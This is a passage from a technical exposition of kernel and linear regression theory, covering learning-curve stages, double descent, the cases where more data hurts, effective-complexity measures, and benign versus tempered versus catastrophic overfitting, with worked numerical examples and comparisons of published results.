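In 100 dimensions there are 100 modes of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. Suppose the eigenvalues for each degree add up to 1 and there are no other modes. Then an interpolator recovers 83% of the linear part of a target, 9% of the quadratic part and 0.3% of the cubic part from 1,000 samples. With 20,000 samples, it recovers 99%, 78% and 9%.

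Until there are enough samples to learn it, the higher-degree part of the target acts like label noise. Canatar and colleagues make this precise by writing the error in each stage as they would for a kernel with equal eigenvalues. The effective noise then includes the power of all higher degrees, and the effective ridge includes their eigenvalues. They simulated a Gaussian kernel on spherical data in 100 dimensions without noise, and over 300 trials the error followed the theory through separate stages near 100 and 5,049 samples.

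Real images vary more in some directions than in others. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation for such data. It approximates the modes by Hermite polynomials in the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data varies most. The components have variances γ_1, γ_2, …. In this approximation, the eigenvalue of a mode is the product of the variances of the components it uses, each counted as often as the component occurs, times a coefficient c_l that depends on the kernel and the degree l. For instance, the square of the first component has eigenvalue c_2γ_1², and the fiftieth component has eigenvalue c_1γ_50. If c_2/c_1 is 0.1, γ_1 is 1 and γ_50 is 0.02, the square of the first component has the larger eigenvalue, so the fit recovers it before the fiftieth component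 and the steps of the staircase overlap.

They prove the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a kernel whose coefficients c_l fall very fast. On CIFAR-5m (a large set of CIFAR-like images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, it predicted learning curves from the data covariance and the target's polynomial coefficients, without a kernel matrix. It breaks down if the kernel is too narrow, and for kernels with a kink at zero distance it also requires data that vary in many directions. It becomes less accurate as datasets get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler data look less Gaussian.

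### The crossover to the noisy rate

When the eigenvalues fall smoothly, the error falls as a power of n, without steps. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) derives the exponent for eigenvalues that fall as i^(−α) and squared target coefficients v_i² that fall as i^(−1−2αr), where a larger r means better alignment. After n samples, about n modes are well learned, and the squared coefficients of the remaining modes sum to order n^(−2αr). For r up to 1, the noise-free error falls at this rate.

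With noise of variance σ², the interpolator's error in excess of σ² is of order n^(−2αr) or σ², whichever is larger. It falls at the noise-free rate until the two terms are equal, at a sample size of order σ^(−1/(αr)), and then levels off. For α = 2 and r = 0.375, one of the simulated pairs, the noise-free error falls as n^(−1.5). Ignoring constants, the plateau begins near 22 samples if σ is 0.1 and near 460 if σ is 0.01. With the best ridge for each n, the error keeps falling after the crossover, but only as n^(−0.6). So an experiment with little noise and a modest sample may show only the fast rate.

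Recent papers had reported much faster rates than classical theory. Cui and colleagues showed that the faster rates apply to noise-free data and the classical ones to noisy data with a tuned ridge, though some people had attributed the gap to the difference between typical and worst-case analysis. Their derivation replaces the features with Gaussian variables, and the height of the plateau depends on that assumption. In Barzilai and Shamir's simulation on a disk, the error from noise appeared to keep rising.

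They also tested the rates on real data with added label noise, estimating α and r from the kernel matrix and the labels, not from the learning curves. For odd against even digits in MNIST, with a polynomial kernel of degree 5, they found α = 1.2 and r = 0.15, so the noise-free error should fall as n^(−0.36). For images of T-shirts against coats in Fashion-MNIST, they found α = 1.3 and r = 0.13. The ridgeless curves agreed well with the predicted slopes, and one Fashion-MNIST curve showed both the fall and the plateau. But at the predicted rate for the digits, halving the error takes about seven times as many samples. Alignment on these tasks is weak, and learning is much slower than in the example with ten modes.

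### Noise on the staircase

The plateau is a result for a fixed set of eigenvalues. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, let the dimension grow with the sample, with n of order d^γ. They take inputs on the sphere and a smooth kernel that depends only on the inner product. The target's power in degree k is at most of order d^(−sk), so a larger s means a smoother target. If ℓ is the whole part of γ, the interpolator's excess error is of the order of the largest of three terms:

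d^ℓ/n, n/d^(ℓ+1) and d^(−(ℓ+1)s).

The first term comes from noise in the modes that the fit has learned, the second from noise spread over the modes it has not learned, and the third from the part of the target it has not yet learned. Between two steps of the staircase, both noise terms shrink as d grows, so there is no plateau. They stay constant only when n is proportional to an integer power of d.

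Zhang and colleagues established in 2025 when interpolation matches the best rate that any method can guarantee. Lu and colleagues later showed how the error changes as the ridge shrinks from its best value to 0. For rough targets the error keeps the best rate throughout, but for smooth targets it is already worse by a power of d at small positive ridges, before the fit interpolates.

The case n = d^1.5 shows why the interpolator is at a disadvantage when the target is smooth. The noise terms are then both of order d^(−0.5), and the threshold between rough and smooth is s = 0.5. If s = 1, the linear part of the target has power of order d^(−1) at most. Estimating its d coefficients from noisy labels adds more error than that, so a good method leaves them out and reaches an error of order d^(−1). The interpolator has to estimate them anyway. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 samples, its error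 is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, up to constants.

The constants in these rates are unspecified, and the matching lower bounds hold only if the target has enough power in the degrees near the current step. Lu and colleagues extend the result beyond the sphere for kernel ridge regression, but only when γ is not a whole number.

### Does this just move the puzzle into the choice of kernel?

An interpolator can learn from few samples largely because its kernel happens to suit the target. The conservation rule holds for any complete set of orthogonal functions, so a kernel that does better than another on some of them must do worse on others. Simon and colleagues describe this as a stronger form of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible targets.

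Given a kernel, input distribution and target, the theory predicts how many samples are needed. It shows that a model with far more modes than samples needs no more data than its large modes require, as long as the target lies in them, whereas counting parameters would suggest that it needs more. The theory also gives a measure of how well the kernel suits the task, which anyone with enough labelled data can compute.

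The theory takes the alignment between kernel and target as given. Karkada and colleagues go somewhat further. In their approximation, a rotation-invariant kernel favours polynomials of low degree in the directions where the data vary most. To be learned from few samples, labels must have this form, which the parity of 21 bits lacks. The mathematics does not imply that the labels people give to photographs have it, and Karkada and colleagues measure the target's coefficients from the labels, as everyone else does.

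## Why does the error peak and then fall again?

The error peaks when the number of features p is close to the number of samples n, because the implicit ridge is then close to zero and nothing damps the noise. With far fewer features than samples, the fit averages the noise out, and with far more, the extra features damp it by acting as a ridge. As p grows, test error can therefore fall, rise to a peak at the interpolation threshold and fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this shape double descent in 2019, although observations of it in particular models go back to 1989.

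### How small singular values multiply the noise

The two-weight example shows the mechanism. One observation, x = (2, 1) with y = 5, gave the minimum-norm weights (2, 1). Suppose the true weights are (1, 3), so that this label contains no noise, and add a second observation at x = (2, 1.1). Its noiseless label would be 5.3, and solving the two equations would give the true weights. But if noise of 0.5 makes the label 5.8, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.1·w2 = 0.8, and the weights become (−1.5, 8). Their squared distance from the true weights is 31.25, compared with 5 for one observation, so the second observation made the estimate worse.

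Let X be the data matrix, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, are about 3.2 and 0.063 here. Solving for the weights undoes the stretching, so it divides the noise along each direction by that direction's singular value. Dividing by 0.063 multiplies the noise by about 16. If the second input had been (1, −2), at right angles to the first, both singular values would have been 2.2, and the same noise would have moved the weights by only 0.22.

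In general, the noise adds σ² times the sum of 1/s_i² to the squared error of the weights, where the s_i are the non-zero singular values. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works out how a new sample changes this sum when there are more features than samples. The sum grows by (1 + a)/b, where b is the squared length of the part of the new input outside the span of the earlier inputs, and a is the squared length of the vector of coefficients that expresses the rest of the new input as a combination of the earlier ones. In the example b is 0.008, and the sum jumps from 0.2 to 255.

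With p independent features of variance 1, a new input has a squared length of about p, but only about p − n of that lies outside the span of n earlier inputs. With 100 features, only about 1% of the hundredth input's squared length lies in a new direction, and the fit has to determine the last weight from that small part. For large Gaussian data matrices, the smallest singular value is about |√n − √p|, which is zero at n = p and grows as n moves away from p.

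### The curve for equal eigenvalues

Hastie and colleagues turned this into formulas for features that are independent with equal variance, so that all the eigenvalues are 1. Let g = p/n, and let r² be the squared norm of the true weights. As n and p grow in a fixed ratio, the excess error (the test error minus σ²) tends to

σ² g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

The second line also follows from the risk formula used earlier, since p equal eigenvalues share n units of learnability and each mode gets 1/g. The implicit ridge κ is then g − 1, which is zero at the threshold. (These are limits. For one special choice of sample points, Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney found an exact curve for finite n and p.)

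The table gives the values for n = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Features p | Smallest singular value, roughly | Excess error, r² = 1 | Excess error, r² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 1.01 | 4.6 |

Below the threshold, r² has no effect on the error, because the model contains every relevant feature and least squares has no bias. Above it, the noise term falls from 10 at 110 features to 0.11 at 1,000. Hastie and colleagues attribute this fall to the norm of the solution, which shrinks as the weights spread over more columns. But the bias also grows, because the n inputs span a shrinking share of the p dimensions.

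In this model, the error in the second descent never falls below the lowest error before the threshold. With r² = 5, the lowest error past the threshold is 3.5, at about 181 features, and ordinary least squares with fewer than about 78 features does better. If r² is at most σ², the interpolator is worse than predicting 0 everywhere, whatever p is. A model with 1,000 features has a lower error than one with 50 if r² is below 0.99, but then predicting 0 would be better than either.

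### When more data hurts

The same formula applies when the model stays fixed and the number of samples grows. Nakkiran takes 1,000 features, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1. The excess error is 0.51 with 500 samples and 0.19 with 900. With 990 it rises to 1.0, the same as predicting 0 without any data. It returns to 0.19 only at about 1,053 samples. Simulated errors, averaged over 50 trials, closely matched the formula.

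In this range, each new sample raises the variance more than it reduces the bias. Discarding 90 of 990 samples would therefore lower the error, though a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peak without discarding any. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) also gives the distribution of the error around its mean, so one can compare confidence intervals for two sample sizes and confirm that the larger sample gives a larger error.

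### When the second descent goes lower

Equal eigenvalues are a bad case for the interpolator because the hidden ridge shrinks the signal by the same proportion as the noise. If the eigenvalues are unequal and the target lies mostly in the large modes, the ridge can shrink the noise by a larger proportion than the signal. In the earlier kernel example, ten modes have eigenvalue 1 and many have eigenvalue 0.0001, with n = 100, σ² = 0.25 and a target of total power 1 in the ten large modes. Suppose the model adds the ten large modes first and then the small ones.

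| Features p | Excess error, ten large modes and the rest small | Excess error, all eigenvalues equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 110 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.93 |
| 10,010 | 0.030 | 0.99 |

Up to the interpolation threshold, the eigenvalues don't affect the error. Beyond it, the small modes act as a ridge penalty that hardly affects the large ones, and by 10,010 features the error has fallen to 0.030, close to the 0.028 at 10 features. Fitting the interpolator doesn't require knowing which ten features matter, as an analyst would need to know to get 0.028.

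*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) points out that the curve also depends on the order in which features enter. If the small modes came first here, the error at 50 features would be 2.25 instead of 0.25, because the model would contain none of the target, which would then act as additional noise.

The second descent can reach a lower error than any model below the threshold, because real models usually lack some relevant features and adding features then reduces the bias. For example, let n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, let all eigenvalues be equal, and suppose that the features still missing carry 5(1 + g)^(−1.5) of the squared weights. The lowest excess error below the threshold is then 4.9, barely better than predicting 0. Past the threshold it is 4.3, at about 350 features. Hastie and colleagues show that this happens when the signal exceeds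 the noise and small models miss enough of the signal. They also study features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new feature then gives more information about the same variables, and in natural settings the error keeps falling as p grows without limit.

### Several peaks

A kernel whose eigenvalues come in blocks can have a peak for each block. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, studied kernels that depend on the inner product of inputs with d independent coordinates. For n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), they bounded the variance by a constant times the sum of the two noise terms from the staircase:

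d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1).

The bound is largest when n is near a whole power of d and smallest halfway between, at n = d^(ℓ+1/2). When n reaches the number of polynomials of some degree, the model is just able to fit that block, and the block's smallest singular values are closest to zero. An upper bound can't prove that peaks exist, but in simulations with 5,000 samples and varying d, the variance peaked at the predicted places.

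The height of each peak depends on the eigenvalues that come after the block. In 100 dimensions, if the eigenvalues for degrees 1, 2 and 3 sum to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, the overfitting coefficient E_0 is 2.1 at 100 samples, 1.3 at 1,000, 2.2 at 5,049 and 1.4 at 30,000. If the three totals are equal, as in the earlier example, the later blocks are large enough to act as a ridge throughout, so E_0 barely peaks and stays between 1.08 and 1.14 from 100 to 2,000 samples.

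Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, found a different source of extra peaks, which exists even when n and p grow in proportion. These peaks can arise when the observations don't all vary along the same features. Suppose that 50 of 100 observations vary only along the first quarter of the features and the other 50 only along the rest. This amounts to two separate regressions with 50 samples each, which reach their thresholds at p = 200 and p ≈ 67 respectively, rather than at p = 100.

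Most cases don't split so neatly, and the paper gives a general rule. The rule links each observation to every feature along which it varies, then pairs as many observations with features as possible, using each at most once. Bias can persist only in features left out of at least one such largest pairing, and the variance peaks where the pairing has no slack left. If every observation varies along every feature and the covariances share the same principal directions, there is only the classical peak at p = n, however much the variances differ. The paper conjectures that this also holds without shared directions. It reports extra peaks after data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of each sample, and two peaks after pooling real gene-expression data with synthetic samples.

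Quantum kernels have the same kind of peak. A circuit of q qubits produces at most 4^q independent features, so the threshold lies at no more than 64 samples for 3 qubits and 1,024 for 5. Kamisoyama and colleagues give a formula for the height of the peak and show how a larger ridge lowers it. They leave for later work the question of whether the error beyond the peak falls below its earlier minimum.

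### Is the peak an artefact of counting parameters?

The main objection is that the number of features is the wrong horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on methods other than neural networks. In the decision-tree experiment, the parameter count grows first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once the tree can't grow further, by averaging more trees. The error follows a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves increases, but only falls as the number of trees increases. The peak occurs where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

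In linear regression, adding features increases the number of fitted coefficients only until the number of features p reaches the number of samples n. "A U-turn on Double Descent" proves that the minimum-norm fit with p > n is the same as ordinary least squares on n components extracted from the data matrix. Features beyond the n-th improve those components, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. Varying the number of components and the number of extra features separately produced peaks at other places, several peaks in one curve, and a second descent in models that never interpolate.

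Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective one. Every predictor in these experiments is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ s_i(x) y_i. The classical degrees of freedom measure the complexity of such a predictor at the training inputs, where an interpolator returns each label exactly, so they equal n for every interpolator. Measures taken at new inputs differ between interpolators. For an interpolator, Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, use n/2 + (n/2)·E‖s(x)‖², and Curth and colleagues use n·E‖s(x)‖².

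Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, use a different measure that works for any predictor. They calculate how many features an ordinary least-squares model would need to have the same gap between test and training error as the predictor. For the "intrinsic" version, the predictor is trained on pure noise, and for the "emergent" version, it is trained on the real labels. For equal eigenvalues and n = 100, the measures are as follows.

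| Features p | Classical | Luan and colleagues | Patil and colleagues, intrinsic | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 495 | 90 | 900 |
| 110 | 100 | 550 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 56 | 41 | 11 |

All the new measures of complexity fall after the threshold, so a model with 1,000 features counts as simpler than one with 90. The errors that Curth and colleagues recorded form U-shaped curves again when plotted against the team's own measure.

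This is a weaker refutation than it sounds. E‖s(x)‖² is the variance of the prediction divided by σ², and the peak in the test error is a peak in that variance, so putting the variance on the horizontal axis is bound to remove the peak. The emergent measure is even more circular. An interpolator has zero training error, so the gap between training and test error is the test error itself, and the measure increases with the test error, which is on the vertical axis. The intrinsic measure avoids this, and is useful for comparing interpolators, because for ridgeless regression it depends on the inputs but not on the labels.

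The effective count does not determine the error either. With equal eigenvalues and n = 100, the measure of Curth and colleagues is 11.1 for both 10 and 1,000 features. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, however, the excess error is 0.11 for 10 features and 4.6 for 1,000, because the larger model has much more bias.

The norm of the weights has the same limitation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, found no double descent when they plotted error against the norm. However, two models on opposite sides of the threshold can have the same norm but different errors. In their experiments with random features, the larger model had the lower error. The formulas for equal eigenvalues give the opposite order. With r² = 5, the average squared norm is 6 at both 50 and 141 features, but the error is 1 at 50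 features and 3.9 at 141. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity.

Another possible explanation is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) both attribute double descent to this number rising and then falling. Curth and colleagues reply that in linear regression the number does not fall once p exceeds n.

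The objection refutes the idea that double descent overturns the trade-off between bias and variance. It also shows that p = n is not special in itself. This fits the singular-value account, since Curth and colleagues find that extra features make the fitted components better conditioned. But relabelling complexity does not solve the practical problem that Nakkiran's model predicts worse when fitted to 990 samples than to 900.

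The fitting rule does affect the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance because it is no longer expected under ordinary training practices such as early stopping. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared two fitting rules on image classifiers of the same design and various widths, using entirely random labels. The best possible loss on such labels is log 10, or about 2.30. At a width near the threshold, single networks trained by gradient descent averaged a loss of 8.66. Averaging the predictions of a separate set of networks of that width, drawn approximately from a Bayesian posterior, gave a loss of 2.30.

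## When does fitting the noise do little harm?

Fitting the noise does little harm when a kernel has a few strong modes and far more weak modes than there are samples, and the weak modes have roughly equal eigenvalues. The weak modes absorb the noise, and because each has little effect on predictions, the noise barely changes predictions at new inputs. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds.

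### Two ways to count weak directions

The number of eigenvalues after the k-th is a poor count of the weak directions, because many of them may be negligible. Bartlett and colleagues use two effective ranks instead:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, both ranks are m. Otherwise both are smaller than the number of eigenvalues, and r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For example, a tail with 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.0001 has 10,100 directions, but r_k is 200 and R_k is about 396.

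The first rank, r_k, determines whether the tail acts like a ridge. Requiring r_k to be much larger than n is the same as the earlier condition that the tail sum S_k is much larger than nλ_{k+1}.

The second rank determines how much noise reaches a new input. What remains there of the interpolator's narrow spikes adds up to an error with variance

nσ² Σ_{i>k} λ_i² / S_k² = σ² n/R_k.

In Tsigler and Bartlett's variance bound at zero ridge, the noise adds about σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to the test error. The k/n term comes from the k strong modes and the n/R_k term from the tail.

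### The theorem

Bartlett and colleagues study linear regression on features that are linear combinations of independent variables that rarely take extreme values. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. If k* is less than a fixed fraction of n, then with high probability and up to constants,

excess error ≤ ‖f*‖² λ_1 · max(√(r_0/n), r_0/n) + σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term comes from signal that the interpolator misses, and the second comes from the noise. The expected excess error is also at least a constant times the second term, whatever the target, so the noise term has the right order of magnitude. If k* exceeds the fixed fraction of n, or if no k satisfies the condition, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ².

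The excess error therefore vanishes as n grows if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to 0. Bartlett and colleagues call eigenvalues that meet these conditions benign. The last two conditions are also necessary, and the first is necessary up to a logarithmic factor. When the first fails badly, there is a target that the interpolator learns poorly with probability at least a quarter.

In practice, the model must have many more dimensions than samples. If it has only slightly more, the small eigenvalues must be nearly equal. They can be more uneven when there are many more of them.

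### What interpolation costs compared with the best ridge

Zhou and colleagues compare the interpolator with ridge regression at the best ridge δ ≥ 0, rather than with the best possible predictor. They call the ratio of the two test errors the cost of overfitting. A difficult target raises both errors, so the ratio isolates the effect of fitting the labels exactly.

They show that the cost of overfitting is at most the overfitting coefficient E_0, for any target and any noise level. The proof starts from the risk formula, in which the test error at ridge δ is E_δ times the sum of the missed signal and the noise variance σ².

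1. E_δ is at least 1, so the error at any δ is at least the bracket.
2. A smaller ridge means a smaller κ and larger learnabilities, so the bracket is smallest at δ = 0.
3. At δ = 0 the bracket equals the interpolator's error divided by E_0.

The interpolator's error is therefore at most E_0 times the best ridge error. No smaller factor works for every target, because when the target is 0 everywhere, an infinite ridge has error σ² and the interpolator has error E_0σ². For any target, the interpolator's error is at least E_0σ².

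Two kernels show how much E_0 can vary. The first is the earlier example, and the second replaces its 10,000 small eigenvalues with 100 with the same sum. As before, n is 100, σ² is 0.25, and the target has total power 1, all of it in the ten large modes.

| | 10,000 small eigenvalues of 0.0001 | 100 small eigenvalues of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ranks r_10 and R_10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Implicit ridge κ | 0.0110 | 0.0011 |
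| Overfitting coefficient E_0 | 1.12 | 11.1 |
| Interpolator's test error | 0.280 | 2.78 |
| Test error with the best ridge | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| Cost of overfitting | 1.01 | 9.8 |

The second kernel has only 110 modes for 100 samples, so it is near the interpolation threshold. The two kernels do almost equally well with a tuned ridge, and the difference appears only when the ridge is 0.

At zero ridge the learnabilities sum to n, so the definition of E_0 can be rewritten as

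1/E_0 = (1/n) Σ_i L_i (1 − L_i).

This is the average unlearned share, 1 − L_i, over the n units of learnability. With 10,000 small eigenvalues, about 90 of the 100 units are in modes the model has hardly learned, and the average is 0.89. With 100 small eigenvalues, about 90 units are in modes with a learnability of 0.9, and the average is 0.09. Fitting noise does little harm when the units that absorb it are spread over so many modes that none of them is close to fully learned.

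With the first kernel, interpolation has only 1% more error than the tuned ridge, although E_0 allows 12%. Most of the 12% comes from estimating ten coefficients from 100 noisy labels, which the tuned ridge also has to do. If the target were 0, the tuned ridge would avoid that error, and interpolation would have the full 12% more.

Zhou and colleagues also bound E_0 by the effective ranks. For any k < n with R_k > n,

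E_0 ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻² (1 − n/R_k)⁻¹,

which gives 1.25 for the first kernel at k = 10. A second bound, with r_k in place of R_k,

E_0 ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻¹ (1 − n/(k + r_k))⁻¹,

gives 1.122 for the first kernel and 12.2 for the second, where the exact values are 1.119 and 11.1. They prove that E_0 tends to 1 exactly when k/n and n/R_k both tend to 0, where k is the first index with k + r_k ≥ n. These are the same two noise conditions as in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, without the condition on r_0.

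By the same argument, every ridge between 0 and the best one has an error within a factor of E_0 of the lowest. If E_0 is close to 1, the error curve is nearly flat over this range, so setting the ridge too low does little harm. All these results are theorems about the risk formula, so they depend on its Gaussian assumption, whereas Bartlett and colleagues assume only independent components with light tails.

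### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their expected test error behaves as n grows on a fixed problem. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to σ², tempered if it tends to a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is tempered. Its error tends to 2σ² because the copied label's noise adds to the test label's.

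They consider a kernel with eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) for some a > 1. The equation for the implicit ridge is then

Σ_i 1/(1 + κ i^a) = n.

When n is large, κ is small and an integral over i approximates the sum. Substituting i = κ^(−1/a) x gives

n ≈ κ^(−1/a) I, where I = ∫ dx/(1 + x^a) from 0 to ∞.

In the same way,

Σ_i L_i² ≈ κ^(−1/a) J, where J = ∫ dx/(1 + x^a)² from 0 to ∞.

Mallinar and colleagues evaluate both integrals, but their ratio is enough. Integrating I by parts gives

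I = a ∫ x^a/(1 + x^a)² dx = a(I − J),

so J = (1 − 1/a) I. The squared learnabilities therefore sum to (1 − 1/a)n, and

E_0 → n/(n − (1 − 1/a)n) = a.

As n grows, κ tends to 0 and the interpolator learns the whole target, so the test error tends to aσ². This limit is 10% above the noise variance σ² when a = 1.1 and twice σ² when a = 2, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule. It is the height of the plateau, which the power-law rates did not give.

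Mallinar and colleagues checked the result with simulated Gaussian features, 10,000 modes and noise of variance 1. With 1,024 samples, the test error was close to the exponent a across a range of values of a. This agreement supports the calculation, but the simulation assumed Gaussian features and so could not test that assumption, and real kernels could behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues show that, for any fixed sequence of infinitely many positive eigenvalues, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to 0 as k grows, tempered if the ratio tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

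| Eigenvalues | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Limit of E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log² i) | about k log k | 0 | 1 |
| i^(−a), a > 1 | about k/(a − 1) | a − 1 | a |
| e^(−i) | 1.58 | infinite | infinite |

When the eigenvalues are e^(−i), the interpolator learns the first n modes almost fully and the rest hardly at all, with only a few in between. The sum of L_i(1 − L_i) is then about 1 for every n, so E_0 is about n. With 100 samples, the interpolator's error is about 100 times what the noise alone would cause. Mallinar and colleagues show that decay as fast as i^(−log i) is enough to make overfitting catastrophic, and they conjecture that the same is true of any decay faster than every power law.

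Benign overfitting needs eigenvalues that fall very slowly but have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues prove that among sequences of the form i^(−a) log^(−b)(i + 1), only those with a = 1 and b > 1 are benign. Even then, convergence is slow. For 1/(i log² i), the risk formula still gives an E_0 of about 1.08 with a million samples.

In a high but finite dimension, the conditions are much easier to meet. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that fall exponentially and add a small constant ε to the first p of them, as happens when every input coordinate contains a little independent noise. Overfitting is benign in this case if and only if p is much larger than n and the total pε is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. For example, adding 0.0001 to 10,000 eigenvalues of the form e^(−i) reduces E_0 at n = 100 from about 100 to 1.04.

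This result requires p to grow with n, so the problem changes as data accumulate. Mallinar and colleagues object that a real task has a fixed dimension, and that most proofs of benign overfitting apply only while n is small relative to it. They regard tempered overfitting as the usual outcome for a fixed task with growing data. The two views are compatible, because a user wants to know E_0 only at their own sample size, where it can be near 1 even for a kernel whose overfitting is catastrophic in the limit.

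### Other norms

Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods prefer other norms. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, in some settings finds the interpolator whose largest weight is smallest. Both norms belong to the family

‖w‖_p = (Σ_j |w_j|^p)^(1/p).

Here p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm and p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute weights. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute weight.

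Earlier results for norms other than the Euclidean one were mostly limited to Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, remove this restriction for every fixed p above 1, including the largest-weight norm. They assume that the features are independent and rarely take extreme values. The target depends on s strong features, and N weak features have the same variance v. If s is much smaller than n, the excess error tends to 0, up to logarithmic factors, when

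v N^(2/q) s^(max(2/p − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ N^(min(2/q, 1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2 this becomes vN ≪ n ≪ N, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. There must be enough weak features to absorb the noise (n ≪ N), but their total strength must be small enough that they don't displace the signal (vN ≪ n).

The condition on N becomes harder to meet as p approaches 1, because minimising a norm with p near 1 puts the weight on a few features, which concentrates the noise. With 100 samples, N must be much larger than 100 for p = 2, than 1,000 for p = 1.5, and than 100,000 for p = 1.25. For the largest-weight norm, the condition on v becomes stricter instead. If N is 10,000 and n is 100, v must be far below 0.000001, compared with 0.01 for the Euclidean norm. Spreading a fit over 10,000 features barely raises the largest weight, so the interpolator also uses the weak features to fit the signal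 unless they are extremely weak.

The proof depends on the smallest norm with which the weak features can fit the residuals left by the strong ones. When there are many weak features, this norm is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals. The interpolator therefore chooses its weights on the strong features approximately by least squares, whatever the value of p. For non-Gaussian inputs, a version of the central limit theorem gives the same conclusion, since combinations of many independent samples are nearly Gaussian.

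This argument fails at p = 1. Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which every feature takes only two values, plus or minus a constant, and there are enough weak features to produce every pattern of signs across the training inputs. The smallest norm needed to fit the residuals is then proportional to the largest residual, so the interpolator minimises the largest residual instead of the squared error. One unusual noise value can then greatly change the weight on the strong feature. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is at least σ² log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it grows with the sample size. With Gaussian inputs of the same variances, the interpolator with p = 1 overfits benignly.

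The example needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, or about 42 million for 20 samples. It shows that the Gaussian theorems don't hold in general, but not that p = 1 fails in ordinary use. A small simulation gives some evidence that it can. With 75 samples and 2,000 cosine features, the interpolator with p = 1 was clearly worse than those for the Euclidean and largest-weight norms.

The positive results still require independent features, and the modes of most kernels are not independent. The 2023 bounds by the same two researchers allow dependent modes but cover only the Euclidean case.

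### Why benign does not mean accurate

An E_0 close to 1 means that the interpolator does about as well as the best ridge, but both may predict badly. If the 10,000 small eigenvalues in the first kernel were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, R_10 would still be 10,000 and E_0 would fall from 1.12 to 1.03. But the small eigenvalues would add up to 100, which would raise κ to 1.04, and the interpolator would recover only 49% of the target in the ten large modes. Its test error would be 0.53 instead of 0.28. Any positive ridge would increase the error further, so the cost of overfitting would be exactly 1 even though the error would be twice the noise.

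The condition on r_0 rules this out. Since κ is at most the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by n, it is at most λ_1 r_0/n. A mode with coefficient v_i adds v_i²/λ_i to the squared norm of the target, and the interpolator misses (κ/(λ_i + κ))² v_i² of its power on average, which is at most κ/4 times that contribution. Adding up the modes gives

missed signal ≤ κ‖f*‖²/4 ≤ ‖f*‖² λ_1 r_0/(4n).

In the first kernel r_0 is 11, so r_0/n is 0.11. In the modified kernel r_0 is 110, more than the number of samples, and the missed signal of 0.26 equals the first bound.

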